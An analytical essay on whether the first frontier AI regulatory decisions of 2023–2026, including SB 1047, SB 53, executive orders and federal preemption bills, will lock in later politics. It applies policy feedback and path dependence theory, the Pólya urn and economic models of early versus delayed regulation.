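# How the first frontier AI regulatory decisions shape later politics

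## The first decisions on frontier AI and what lock-in would mean

Governments made their first rules for frontier AI, the most capable models, between 2023 and 2026. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. In 2024 the European Union enacted a general AI law, and the governor of California vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that by October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws, while President Donald Trump's administration had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from writing them. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by the start of December 2026.

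Many people in these fights have said that the early results will be hard to undo. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called one plan to override state laws a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, warned that blocking state laws could entrench the industry's power. The morning after the November 2026 midterm elections, the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the vote "may have just decided the future of AI", but added that nothing was certain. Campaigners have an obvious motive to say such things, though they could be right.

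Political scientists call a process path dependent when early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely and reversal harder. Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, in which an early outcome persists even when conditions or governments change. For example, a state that has hired AI inspectors will probably hire a few more because of path dependence. It would be lock-in if the inspectors kept their jobs under a governor who campaigned on dismissing them.

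### What counts as frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so a model can leave the frontier simply because better ones appear. A relative definition is awkward to write into a statute, so legislators have looked for something they can count, usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) justifies this choice by noting that developers have reached higher capabilities through ever larger training runs, and that many of those capabilities, such as automated hacking, can serve harmful ends as well as useful ones. It advises regulators to update the thresholds as the technology changes and to use other measures alongside them.

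The European Union sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while American rules and bills often use 10²⁶, ten times as many. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Many American bills also consider a developer's finances, so that the heavier duties fall on large companies. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, uses the 10²⁶ threshold to define a frontier model but reserves most duties for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors.

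### Federal law, state law and preemption

In the United States, Congress and the fifty state legislatures can all regulate an AI company, so a developer based in California that does business in New York may have to obey federal, California and New York rules. Where valid federal and state laws conflict, the Constitution gives priority to the federal one. When federal law displaces state law, this is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption, either because nobody could obey both laws or because Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room.

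A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. The federal minimum wage is a floor because states may require employers to pay more. Two AI proposals before Congress in late 2026 differed on which to set. The FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling by barring states from placing new duties on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress published in outline in November, would let states go further. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling".

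Supporters of a ceiling want a single set of rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, says it would set a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules. The White House went further in its March 2026 framework, arguing that states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (quoted in Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Supporters of a floor answer that states have acted while Congress did not. Few bills fit either position completely. The FRONTIER Act would leave in place states' general laws, laws protecting minors and rules for people who use AI, and an earlier draft from the same sponsors would have let its preemption expire after three years.

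Congress can also forbid state rules without setting any of its own. The Institute for Law & AI gives the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 as a precedent, in which Congress cut back federal control of airlines and stopped the states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services". The moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 was much broader. It would have covered nearly any state law regulating AI models or systems, with exceptions for generally applicable laws and a few others. The institute compares it to a ban on state laws regulating airplanes as such.

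A president cannot do any of this alone. An executive order instructs federal agencies; it cannot repeal a state law, and the next president can revoke it. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws therefore works indirectly, by creating a task force to sue states and raising the prospect of withholding federal money from those with "onerous" AI laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers the order's success far from certain in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), and the privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House has also put political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum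 in 2026*.

Whether the first federal law sets a floor or a ceiling for state laws probably matters more for lock-in than how strict it is. If a weak federal law is only a floor, all fifty state legislatures can still pass stronger ones. If it is a ceiling, only Congress can correct it, which requires passage in both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each to override a veto.

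### The main decisions, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI |
| June 2024 | The European Union enacts the AI Act |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
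| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a lighter California law |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws |
| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House publishes a framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws |
| Spring 2026 | The Illinois legislature passes SB 315, which is law by October |
| Early June 2026 | Trump signs an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models |
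| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan publish a draft of the Great American AI Act |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win control of both chambers of Congress |
| 19 November 2026 | Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer publish the SAFE AI Act outline |

This list contains many reversals for so short a period. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. SB 53 became law exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047, and the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both bills. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the moratorium failed after state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it. Within six months, the president was pursuing much the same goal through an executive order. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation*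 (2026) lists "Targeting State Regulations" first among that order's elements.

The federal bills have moved slowly. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

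The midterms may change that. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), and the new Congress sits from January 2027. Hashim expects it to pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, within months. But Trump keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*), and Londono (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*) expects light-touch rules instead because of that veto. Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) thinks a federal standard is possible but still expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election.

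### Coalitions, agendas and institutional capacity

Whether the early decisions "shaped later politics" is too loose a question to answer, because several quite different things could have become fixed.

Coalitions are one thing the first decisions could lock in. These are the companies, groups, officials and voters who act together for or against a kind of rule. Lock-in would mean that the first fights settled who organised and on which side. In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By 2026 AI industry donors and AI safety donors were funding rival political committees in congressional races. If companies or parties keep changing sides after that, the early coalitions did not lock in.

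The agenda is the set of problems and proposals that lawmakers treat as open for decision, and it can stay the same while laws come and go. American bills still tend to use a high compute threshold, which CSIS traces to Executive Order 14110, even though the order has had no legal force since January 2025. This looks like a small example of the agenda persisting, but the history of shutdown powers is a reason not to read too much into such cases. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to switch off a dangerous model, and CSIS found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left this out. The FRONTIER Act later reopened the subject, which could reasonably have seemed closed in late 2025 after the veto of SB 1047. It proposed to let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time.

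Institutional capacity is the staff, money, expertise and legal powers that let a public body act. It does not always share the fate of the law that created it. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body from the Biden years, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but by June 2026 the body had agreements to evaluate the models of five leading developers. Conversely, the defeat of a bill can leave an agency unbuilt but the losing side better organised than before. So evidence that an early decision had a lasting effect on coalitions is not evidence that it had one on capacity.

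### Three tests of lock-in

An outcome can last without being locked in, either because everyone still likes it or because nobody has got round to changing it. Distinguishing lock-in from these cases takes at least three tests, and the AI record, which covers about three years, provides too little evidence to meet any of them comfortably.

One test of lock-in is whether the later outcome would probably have differed without the early decision. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, for example, New York and Illinois might have copied it, or Congress might have been readier to override it in 2025. Since we can't observe what would have happened, the usual substitute is to compare places that decided differently, but these places watch one another. New York's legislature passed RAISE nine months after the California veto, so New York is hardly an independent case.

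CSIS's comparison of Europe and the United States is more useful, and on the whole it counts against lock-in. Europe legislated early and California's first attempt failed, yet both ended up asking developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take steps to reduce them. According to CSIS, the American proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. If both sets of rules drew on industry practice, the early decisions may have mattered less than they seemed to at the time. They still had some lasting effect, because the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm.

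Outside events make the remaining effect of the 2024 veto even harder to isolate. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human direction. Within weeks, the model had prompted the White House, which had opposed new rules, to briefly explore a government review of the most capable systems before release.

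One test of lock-in is whether an outcome survives a change of government. Biden's executive order did not, but executive orders are the easiest kind of rule to undo, so its failure is weak evidence about how durable statutes are. The state laws have not yet been tested, because the governors who were in office when California, New York and Illinois enacted them were all still there in December 2026. SB 53 will get its first test when Newsom leaves office in January 2027, though a change of government is not a real test if the new government agrees with the old one. The test is harder to apply to defeated proposals. The lack of a federal frontier law has lasted through two presidencies, but bills stall in Congress for ordinary reasons, as those eleven did in the summer of 2026, and it would be rash to attribute their delay to anything that happened in 2023 or 2024.

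*Did reversal become harder with time?* Answering this requires comparing how hard reversal was on at least two dates, and preferably many. The obstacles that matter (money spent on compliance, careers, court rulings, and voters who have come to expect protection) build up slowly, and companies had been complying with SB 53 for less than a year by December 2026. The nearest thing to a series is the run of attempts in Congress to displace state AI laws. The 2025 proposal was a ten-year moratorium with no federal safety standard in exchange. The June 2026 proposal was a three-year limit on state laws about AI development, with federal duties attached, and the FRONTIER Act of July confined its preemption to the subjects it would itself regulate. The concessions offered for preemption do appear to have grown. Perhaps the state laws had acquired defenders whom Congress had to win over, which is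 what early lock-in would look like. But Trahan may have wanted a federal safety law in any case, and Mythos had alarmed Washington in between. Three attempts in little more than a year are too few to separate these explanations.

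## How a law or a defeat can change later politics

A law becomes harder to reverse when it changes the people who could reverse it, or the voters and donors they depend on. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the effects of an adopted policy on the interests, beliefs and institutions that shape later policy. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in a 1935 book on tariffs that "new policies create a new politics", but for decades most political scientists treated laws as a product of politics and rarely as a cause of it. By the early 1990s scholars were using the word feedback for a wide range of claims, some of them incompatible, and Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, tried to sort them out. Policies can give people resources and incentives or change how they understand the world, and either effect can reach officials, organised groups or the general public.

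Pierson gave many examples but admitted that nobody knew how common the effects were. Examples show that a mechanism can work, but to learn whether this one applies to frontier AI, we need to say in advance what evidence would count against it.

### Benefits that create defenders

Congress paid pensions to Union veterans of the Civil War, and after it first improved them, the veterans organised to demand more. This is the simplest form of feedback, in which a benefit gives people a reason to defend it. But people who gain from a law can leave the campaigning to others and still benefit. Some laws happen to solve this problem. Sweden let trade unions run the unemployment funds, which gave workers a private reason to join a union, and Pierson reports that in countries with this arrangement union membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level. In the United States, the American Association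 of Retired Persons sold older people health insurance before Medicare existed, and afterwards sold them policies to fill Medicare's gaps. People joined for the insurance, and the association grew into a lobby for the elderly that no other country has matched.

The public gets no money from frontier AI laws, only a somewhat lower chance of disaster, spread over the whole population. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) argue in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that the beneficiaries of such laws rarely become an effective force, because each person's stake is too small. They allow an exception where a law brings income to the people who provide some service under it, which for AI would be auditors and testing companies. So a law that requires outside audits should, within a few years, have auditors lobbying to keep it, while a law that only requires developers to publish documents should have no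 such lobby. The prediction fails if the auditors stay out of politics, or if the publication-only laws gain equally active defenders beyond the groups that originally campaigned for them.

A policy can also organise the people who bear its costs. Patashnik points out in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that a policy can itself generate the backlash against it. Pierson's example comes from David Vogel's history of business lobbying. The regulatory laws of the early 1970s applied to companies in many industries at once, so executives who had thought of themselves as steelmakers or grocers began to see a common interest. They formed the Business Roundtable and revived the Chamber of Commerce. Frontier AI laws instead use thresholds that single out a few developers. If Vogel is right about the cause, opposition to these laws should stay narrower than opposition to laws covering AI in general. If companies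 far below the thresholds fought frontier bills as hard as the companies above them, that would be evidence against his explanation, though a small company might do so because it expects the thresholds to fall.

### Messages about what government is for

Officials tend to reuse policies that worked before. The political scientist Hugh Heclo found that once the British and Swedish governments had used social insurance for one risk, they treated it as the natural answer to the next. Officials can also learn what to avoid. In both countries, reformers of every party began by wanting to replace the old poor law, which they thought degrading. In the United States, Civil War pensions created a lobby of veterans, but middle-class reformers saw them as a scandal of political patronage, which helped to hold back federal social spending until the New Deal.

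Voters can also learn from policy. Patashnik and Zelizer cite Suzanne Mettler's finding that the G.I. Bill, which paid for veterans' education after the Second World War, gave them a deeper sense of civic obligation. But voters must first notice a policy, and Pierson borrows two conditions for this from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. People must experience an outcome that makes them ask what caused it, and they must be able to trace it to the government and then to someone they can reward or punish. Shoppers seldom connect the price of a car with trade policy, for example, though a steelmaker can trace its profits to a tariff.

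A frontier AI law does badly on both conditions, because when it works, it prevents a disaster and voters see nothing happen. Passing one should therefore barely change public opinion. If support for AI regulation rose faster in California after SB 53 than in similar states without such a law, that would refute the prediction and suggest that voters respond to a law as a signal even when they can't see its effects.

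The effect should be much stronger among officials. Pierson expects policy learning to matter most when few people take part, when the subject is technically difficult, and when drafters are working out the options rather than choosing between them. Frontier AI bills fit these conditions well, so later bills should reuse the definitions and structure of earlier ones, even when their sponsors disagree about how strict to be. This prediction would be wrong if drafters who had the earlier texts regularly started from scratch. Predicting that officials will copy earlier bills is safer than predicting which lesson they will draw from a failure. Americans still disagree about the lessons of Vietnam and the War on Poverty, and legislators could read the veto of SB 1047 as proof that the bill was too strict or only that it came too early.

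### Agencies that gain skill and allies

Sweden and Britain both faced mass unemployment in the 1930s. Sweden had run public works programmes, so its administration could already put people to work and was well placed to try the deliberate public spending that John Maynard Keynes recommended. Britain's administration was built to pay unemployment insurance, and found it much easier to pay more benefits than to create jobs. Similarly, during the energy crisis of the 1970s, the US government had too little expertise in oil and gas to intervene on a large scale, as a result of earlier policy.

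Pierson nevertheless thought the claims about state capacity were the least well established. Good civil servants can move from one task to another, so a past policy matters only where the work needs specialised skill, typically when officials must closely oversee something complicated. Testing frontier models is that kind of work. But skill is not enough without political allies. Wisconsin adopted unemployment insurance early partly because it had a network of experts who had promoted such policies, but a comparison with four other states showed that experts achieved little without the legislature's support. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how the Department of Housing and Urban Development tried to reduce residential segregation around 1970, with support from courts and advocacy groups, but had too little independence to withstand the backlash.

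If this mechanism applies to AI, Congress is likely to give new duties to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models, because no other civilian agency could start as quickly. Evidence against the mechanism would be Congress giving the work to a department with no testing staff, or states without a technical agency writing laws as demanding as those of states with one.

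### Investments made in order to comply

Policies also persist because people have arranged their lives or businesses around them. After the Second World War, American housing and transport policy encouraged families to buy houses in the suburbs, and the suburbs then limited what later governments could do about energy or school desegregation. Pierson's best case is pensions, because he can compare two countries. Since 1939 American workers have paid for the pensions of people already retired, so a switch to private saving would make one generation pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. Ronald Reagan could not restructure the system. In Britain, Labour and Conservative governments had kept replacing each other's schemes, so no earnings-related pension had matured, and Margaret Thatcher was able to move much pension provision to the private sector.

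Companies that obey an AI law hire staff, write procedures and change how they test models, but these commitments don't necessarily lead them to defend the law. In his later work, Pierson warns against describing such commitments as sunk costs, because money already spent gives nobody a reason to do anything. The commitments matter because the present arrangement continues to provide a benefit, while a new one would need new investment. This protects a rule against replacement by a different rule, but does little to protect it against repeal, after which a company could simply dismiss its compliance staff.

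So we should expect companies that comply with SB 53 to prefer federal bills that copy its requirements to equally strict bills that do not, and to put up little resistance to outright repeal. If they instead spent money defending SB 53 against repeal, they would need some other motive, perhaps a wish to hold smaller rivals to the same standard. But the state laws largely copied what the big developers were already doing, so those developers may have preferred the SB 53 format before the law existed. The only clean test of whether the law created the preference is a duty that no company performed before the law required it.

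### Increasing returns and the urn

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, reserves the term path dependence for processes in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive compared with the alternatives. Economists call this increasing returns. Pierson rejects the looser meaning of path dependence, that history matters, because it is true of nearly everything. The economist Brian Arthur had worked out that technologies behave this way when they cost a lot to set up, people get better at them with practice, each user gains when others make the same choice, and people try to back whichever option they expect to win. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which kept its place against later and supposedly better layouts, although critics deny that they were better.

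The Pólya urn illustrates the logic. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. The chance that the first ball is red is 1/2. If it is, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. Another red raises it to 3/4. If the urn later holds 50 red balls among 100, drawing a red raises the share only to 51/101, or about 50.5 per cent. A red draw therefore raises the chance of red on the next draw by nearly 17 percentage points when it comes first, but by about half a point at this later stage.

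After any number of draws, every possible mixture in the urn is equally likely. After three draws, for example, the urn may have gained zero, one, two or three red balls, each with probability 1/4. The mixture always settles somewhere, but nobody can say at the start where. An early lead is also weaker than it looks, because even after a first red, black ends up in the majority one time in four.

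In the urn, a late draw can predict the outcome as well as an early one while having much less effect on it. If you learn only that the fiftieth draw was red, you should expect the urn to finish, on average, two-thirds red, just as you should if you learn only that the first draw was red. This is because a red draw that late is a sign that the urn was already mostly red. If you instead forced the fiftieth draw to be red, the expected final share of red would rise only from 50 to about 51 per cent. A correlation between California's first decision and what other states did later would therefore not settle which caused what.

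Politics resembles the urn in several ways. Existing groups last because an organisation is expensive to start and cheap to continue, and because donors want to back one that others are backing. Theda Skocpol counted 40 very large American voluntary associations founded before 1900, and 19 of them kept more than one per cent of the population as members for at least fifty years. Winners can use their office to rewrite the rules in their own favour. Beliefs also persist, because people notice what confirms them. Pierson argues that mistakes last longer in politics than in business, because no competitor takes over an agency that performs badly and because changing course hurts today's politicians while the benefits arrive in somebody else's term. David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, refused to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem" when an adviser raised the long-term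 finances of Social Security.

In other ways the comparison breaks down:

- Nobody takes balls out of the urn, whereas governments repeal things, as Trump did with Biden's executive order.
- Each ball counts the same, but a court ruling or a frightening new model can outweigh years of small steps.
- Chance decides the draws, while lobbyists can see the state of play and choose when to spend their money.
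- The chance of red exactly equals red's share. Pierson suspects that many real processes have only two stable outcomes. If the chance rose with the square of the number of balls, a first red would make the second red 4/5 likely, and the urn would end almost entirely one colour.
- A government can sometimes order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did in moving to metric measures.

The effect of an early decision also depends on which groups already existed. Congress, the parties and the technology companies' lobbyists were established before anyone proposed a frontier AI law, and one early vote could hardly change them much. The groups devoted to catastrophic risk were small and new. In a 1993 essay, Pierson expected policy feedback to be strongest where interest groups are not yet well established. His example was the American women's movement of the early 1960s, when even weak federal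 initiatives such as state commissions affected who organised. If he is right, the early AI decisions should have clearly changed the new safety groups and barely changed the parties. This expectation would be wrong if a party reversed its position because of a single early bill, or if safety groups had the same size and methods in states that passed laws and states that rejected them.

Many accounts of path dependence begin with a critical juncture, a short period in which several outcomes are possible and the choice made has lasting effects. Pierson separates the two ideas, because a juncture is critical only if some mechanism carries its effects forward, and a path can also start from a small event that nobody noticed. A critical juncture can be recognised only afterwards. If 2023 to 2026 was one, shocks and elections of similar size should move AI policy less and less as the years pass.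 If a late shock overturned the settled arrangements as easily as an early one, that would show the period was not a critical juncture.

### Policies that undo themselves

A policy can create the opposition or disappointment that later weakens it, which is called self-undermining feedback. The urn behaves similarly if each drawn ball instead goes back with a ball of the other colour. After a first red, the chance of another red falls to 1/3, and over time the urn drifts towards half and half whatever happened at the start. Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argued that self-undermining feedback is likely to be highly common, although most research had looked for policies that strengthen themselves.

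Five years later, *When Policies Undo Themselves* (Jacobs and Weaver 2015) described three ways a policy can undermine its own support. Well-organised interests may suffer losses they did not foresee when the law passed. Politicians may find that voters respond to warnings about a policy's costs, because people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. Or new alternatives may appear, and people who once defended the law as the only option may stop defending it.

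The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, a case from Patashnik and Zelizer, illustrates the second process well. Congress added prescription drug cover to Medicare and charged older people for it, with richer people paying more, up to $800. Opponents falsely claimed that everybody would pay the full $800. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later, although it had passed by a large majority.

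Other reforms fail because nobody has much reason to fight for them. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, Congress made places in 227 congressional districts eligible without adding money, and each place's share was too small for anyone to miss when the programme ended a few years later. Social Security nearly failed too, because it began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay pensions until 1942. In 1939 Congress brought the date forward and raised the payments. Patashnik and Zelizer also look at whether reformers removed their opponents' means of fighting back. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also provided for abolishing the board that had protected them from competition. But the 1986 tax reform left Congress's procedures for tax bills unchanged, and the loopholes returned.

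State frontier AI laws share several of these weaknesses. Their benefits are small and hard to see, and the companies that dislike them keep all their money and access. Some support for these laws may depend on recent alarm. Patashnik and Zelizer wondered in 2013 whether a booming stock market would one day make the financial rules of 2010 look like a relic of an old crisis, and a few years without a serious incident could do the same to AI rules. The theory of self-undermining feedback predicts that if a developer complied fully with a state law and still caused a serious incident, the law would lose supporters and legislators would look for a different kind of rule. If they instead extended the law to more companies, it would have proved stronger than its design suggests.

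### Is path dependence too easy to claim?

Feedback occurred in nearly all the cases so far. Andrea Campbell, a political scientist whom Patashnik and Zelizer quote, compares this to a fault in research on social movements, which tended to study movements that had formed and so could not explain why others had not. Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, draw a similar lesson from public reactions to the Affordable Care Act, which is that feedback does not always occur and other influences can offset it.

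The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that path dependence matters only when people could have avoided it with what they knew at the time. They think this is rare because investors who can see a better option have a strong incentive to pay for it. Pierson replies that constitutions and tax codes can't be patented or financed with venture capital, and that politicians seldom plan beyond the next election.

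## Models of regulating early or waiting

Liebowitz and Margolis would blame lawmakers for choosing a bad path only if the lawmakers could have known better at the time, and with a new technology they seldom can. While the industry is small, nobody can tell which rules it needs, and by the time somebody can, the industry may be strong enough to block them. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes this as a race between policymakers and the rise of a new interest group. Callander, who teaches at Stanford's business school, makes the argument without equations, so its strength depends on whether each step is plausible.

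### Callander's race

With an old, stable technology, regulators can simply pass the best rule before the industry grows, but nobody yet knows the best rule for AI. Callander assumes that people learn about harms mostly by using the technology, because a laboratory can't show its effects on society. Under this assumption, regulators learn faster when the industry grows faster.

A regulator learns more about what to do as an industry grows, but the industry also gains political power, which makes regulating it harder. Callander follows the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that anyone predicting a political outcome should look more at the interest groups on each side than at opinion polls. A group's influence depends on how many voters work for its companies and their suppliers, whether those voters live in places that decide elections, how much money it has, and how much the public sympathises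 with it. An industry usually gains these advantages as it grows, though not in strict proportion.

Callander's main evidence is the crypto industry, which used the huge market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political donor of the 2024 American election cycle. This shows how quickly a young industry can buy influence, but the argument requires an example of an industry blocking a rule that regulators had only recently come to want, and crypto isn't one. Growth may also create opponents, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI, and Olson's method would include them too.

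The race can also lock in one technology. The first companies into the market are the first to gain political influence, and if a newcomer with a different technical approach threatens to overtake them, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers expect this, so they copy the leaders' approach and leave the alternatives unexplored. When a technology stays ahead because of increasing returns, it has at least improved with practice. Callander sees no such benefit here, because the lobbying only protects the leaders' profits.

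One remedy is to give an agency authority over AI in advance. Congress could still overrule the agency, but only by passing a law, which usually takes sixty votes in the Senate. The industry could then no longer avoid regulation just by blocking legislation. Callander asks how finance would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s rather than after. A simpler version is to designate one existing agency, so that companies can't shop among several for the friendliest. Callander concedes that the industry might capture the agency, and thinks a new body devoted to AI would be less vulnerable. One could argue the reverse, because an agency that regulates only one industry hears mostly from that industry.

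The other remedy is to let companies grow but stop their market power from becoming political power. Regulators could separate the parts of the industry that have the most money from the parts that have many jobs and a popular message. Callander hopes that a divided industry would lobby against itself and so reveal what it knows about the technology's dangers. But Callander also reports, from a working paper with a colleague, that companies' private knowledge of harms becomes harder to extract as market competition increases. Competition in lobbying may work differently from competition in the market, but the chapter doesn't explain when it would.

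In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates company influence as reversible. Barnett puts further progress in algorithms and the release of dangerous models in the worst category, almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, by an estimated threefold to sixtyfold each year. If Barnett is right, governments should hurry to track AI chips while most computing power is still in a few large data centres.

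### How fast to let the industry grow

Callander takes the industry's growth largely as given. Other economists have asked how fast a government should let it grow, and their answers depend on how people learn about harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a technology's risk as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may prove disastrous. If disaster comes, each sector using the new technology may be unable to switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Their numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster lies ahead, arriving after 20 years on average if it does. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance, and by Bayes' rule it falls to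 about 8 per cent after 20 such years.

A planner who counted everyone's losses would let a sector adopt the new technology once the extra output outweighed the expected loss. The expected loss is the yearly chance of disaster, times the one-half chance that the sector can't switch back, times the discounted value of everything it would then lose. The yearly chance of disaster starts at 1 per cent (20 per cent times one in twenty). Sectors that could do little damage adopt first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

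In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and a short delay gives up little compared with the large future gains. Private companies adopt sooner than the planner would because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes, or a regulatory sandbox that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They warn that the answers depend on numbers nobody knows well.

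Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm is discovered only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and has a 35 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each. The second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. Over one period, the expected value of full adoption is negative, at 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, and if the government can reverse adoption, it will keep AI only if it is safe. The second period is then worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, which brings the total to +0.185, so the government should adopt AI fully. If adoption cannot be reversed, the total for full adoption falls to −0.76 and the best course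 is not to start.

In Gans's model, adoption is either reversible or irreversible, and the government knows which from the start. Callander argues that adoption becomes harder to reverse as the industry grows. A government that speeds up adoption in order to learn may therefore be unable to act on bad news by the time it gets any.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both as time passes and as the technology is used. They recommend a cap on how far a company can scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result across everything a company might know or want, and that it is the only such policy a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Their proof concerns the regulator's willingness to keep enforcing the limit, while Callander worries about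 its ability to do so.

### The race in numbers

The figures in this illustrative example are invented. They assume that knowing the right rule and being able to pass it are independent.

| Year | Chance of knowing the right rule | Chance of still being able to pass it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 80% | 25% | 20% |

Year 3 is the best single date. Suppose, though, that in year 1 Congress could pass a law that gave an agency authority over AI but left the rules for later. The law has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and it would raise the chance of passing a rule in year 5 from 25 to 50 per cent. The chance of ending up with the right rule is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36 per cent.

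That is slightly better than acting at any single date. If a failed agency law rules out another attempt, the advantage over acting in year 3 disappears once the agency's chance of getting a rule through in year 5 drops below about 42 per cent. A captured agency's chance could easily be lower than that.

The table also counts a wrong rule as useless but not harmful. If a wrong rule instead does half as much harm as the right one does good, and the right rule scores 100, then year 1 scores −18, year 3 scores 15 and year 5 scores 17.5, so waiting until year 5 becomes the best of the three. The agency route still scores highest, at 31.5. The amount of harm a wrong rule does is therefore central to the dispute over acting early, and some history supports the opponents of early rules.

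### Early rules that aged badly

In 1865 the British Parliament required every self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of at least three and a person walking at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. These Red Flag Acts, which built on a law of 1861, addressed real dangers. The vehicles were steam engines weighing up to fourteen tons, which frightened horses and had already killed people. But by the 1880s and 1890s inventors were building far lighter cars, and the law treated them the same. Parliament didn't abolish the flag and raise the limit to fourteen miles an hour until 1896. Critics say the Acts made Britain lose its early lead in cars to France, Germany and the United States, which is plausible, though one country's history can't prove it.

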